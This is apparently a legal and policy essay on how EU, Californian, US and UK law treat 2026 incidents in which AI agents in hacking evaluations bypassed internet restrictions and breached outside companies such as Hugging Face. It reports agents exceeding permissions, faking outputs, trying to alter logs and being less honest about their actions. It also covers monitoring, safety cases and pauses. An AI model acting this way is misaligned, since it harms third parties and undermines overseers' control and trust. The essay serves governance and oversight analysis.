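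A court might avoid that result by considering only where the agent acted. The developer would then lose its exemption but face few duties, because Article 60 deals with high-risk systems, and an agent built to solve hacking exercises is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Reporting duties before release

The reporting duty in Article 55 seems more likely to apply, because it covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and does not depend on the testing rules. Anthropic is a provider of the models it sells. Providers must report "serious incidents", which include serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The incident involving several hundred rows of company data could qualify if the data described people in the EU. The Code of Practice goes further by setting a five-day deadline for signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic,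 to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could rely on the exclusion in Article 3(63) for its unreleased research model.

In California, labelling work as research does not exempt a model above SB 53's threshold. It is harder to show that the event meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage is far below $1 billion, so the only category that could apply is deception that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

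The evidence on deception is mixed. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked outputs and that agents tried to alter logs, but also that the fakes were obvious trials and agents rarely seemed to intend to deceive people. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce it, but that exception probably would not help OpenAI, since the exercises were meant to test hacking, not lying to the company. Whether the incident meets the catastrophe condition is less clear. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, which fits the condition well, but a company could reply that agents looking for exam answers did not come close to causing mass casualties.

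If the incident qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to file a report. The deadline was 3 August if discovery came on 19 July, but it would have passed before the attack on Hugging Face began if discovery came in late May, when a team first noticed agents getting online. A company probably can't discover an incident, in the legal sense, before its seriousness is visible, although this reading rewards companies whose teams don't share information. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may never learn which date OpenAI used or whether it filed.

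The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem of definition in comments on a proposed American framework. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, the United States still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

How a company reads the law also matters for SB 53's duties on internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the Californian and EU rules, applies its risk process to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally". A research model under evaluation arguably hasn't been deployed in either sense. SB 53's wording seems broader, because testing a model is one way of using it and the statute's definition of catastrophic risk mentions development. No court has considered either reading.

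### Laws that apply whatever the activity is called

The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies only if the person knows the access is unauthorised. Neither offence depends on whether the activity is research, so calling it research is not a defence.

Intent is the more likely defence. Nobody can prosecute an agent, and OpenAI's staff did not decide to attack Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when its chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". A well-meaning intruder can still break both laws, but both require that somebody intended the access or at least knew about it. Staff who watched an agent enter a stranger's network and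 let it continue would therefore have a much weaker defence than staff who found out afterwards. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it first saw signs of the problem.

A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. The injured company would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and OpenAI has published evidence that could support such a claim. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that the monitors it had at the time were not running on these tests. The company might still struggle to recover money, because courts often restrict damages for purely financial loss.

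Under the GDPR, a victim company that learns of a breach of personal data also generally has 72 hours to notify its regulator. Two of Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so this duty did not help the people in the database until somebody read the test records.

### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI responded partly by stopping some work, though no law required it to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 20 September an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions again. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology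 site IT之家.

At the end of September the company also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the September pause. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions.

Anthropic's record is less clear. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, links the company's incidents to a temporary halt in training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any incident.

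OpenAI's proposal of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, comes closer to a rule. Under it, developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. Once the team has written its case, another employee looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent, and the team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alarm in time, training stops automatically.

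These are early guidelines, and OpenAI calls the full safety case an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. OpenAI addressed some of these gaps in November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), under which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. Frontier training also takes place without live internet access under this policy.

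This is nearly the reverse of Article 2(8), because it treats research as a stage with its own conditions instead of exempting it. But the company writes the conditions, judges whether it has met them and can change them later.

### Outside evaluators and official action

Embedded evaluators are meant to provide an outside judgement. In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the agreements fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there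 are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which allow OpenAI to remove confidential information from reports but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms offer real protection, but they would not have answered the question about late May, because much of the evidence on who knew what would be in staff messages.

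METR wants independent investigations to examine the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR accepts that a full investigation could take months. METR can only ask for the access an investigation needs, but a government can compel it. California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. No court has tested that allegation. In the EU, it is unclear whether the Commission's August requests for information related to these incidents.

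The companies themselves have asked for binding rules. *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national requirements based on capability. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide capability limits, which a developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), they would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

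Perplexity, unlike a FLOP count, would reflect a better training method that needed less computation. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Whether stricter rules would deter testing

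Much of what is known about these risks comes from tests that went wrong. AISI says it exists to uncover the kind of behaviour those tests revealed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes a similar case for cautious internal use, which revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. If developers were fined for every failed test, they could protect themselves by running fewer or easier tests, and dangerous abilities would be discovered after release.

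The strength of this objection depends on what the rule requires. A rule that kept all of a product's safeguards switched on would ruin many tests. OpenAI found that its production set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these exercises, so a test run that way would reveal little about the underlying model. Monitoring, by contrast, does not make an agent less capable, although an agent that knows it is being monitored may behave better. OpenAI estimates that its expanded system adds about 20 per cent to the computation it monitors. A company training frontier models can afford that, but it could be a serious expense for a small non-profit evaluator.

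Anthropic points out that a test is less realistic without internet access, and that a model that performs well offline may behave quite differently online. AISI still allows tests with internet access, but its staff must now justify that access each time instead of getting it by default. Legislators could require the same for the most capable models without deciding what counts as research.

The objection is strongest against penalties for incidents. Anthropic found its three cases by searching 141,006 old runs, which nobody had required it to do, and a company that expected a fine for each discovery would have good reason not to look. The AI Act already offers a partial answer by protecting participants in its regulatory sandboxes from fines when they act in good faith. Similar protection for incidents that developers report promptly would remove some of the fear. But it would not make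 developers look for incidents, so the law would also have to require them to keep and review their test records.
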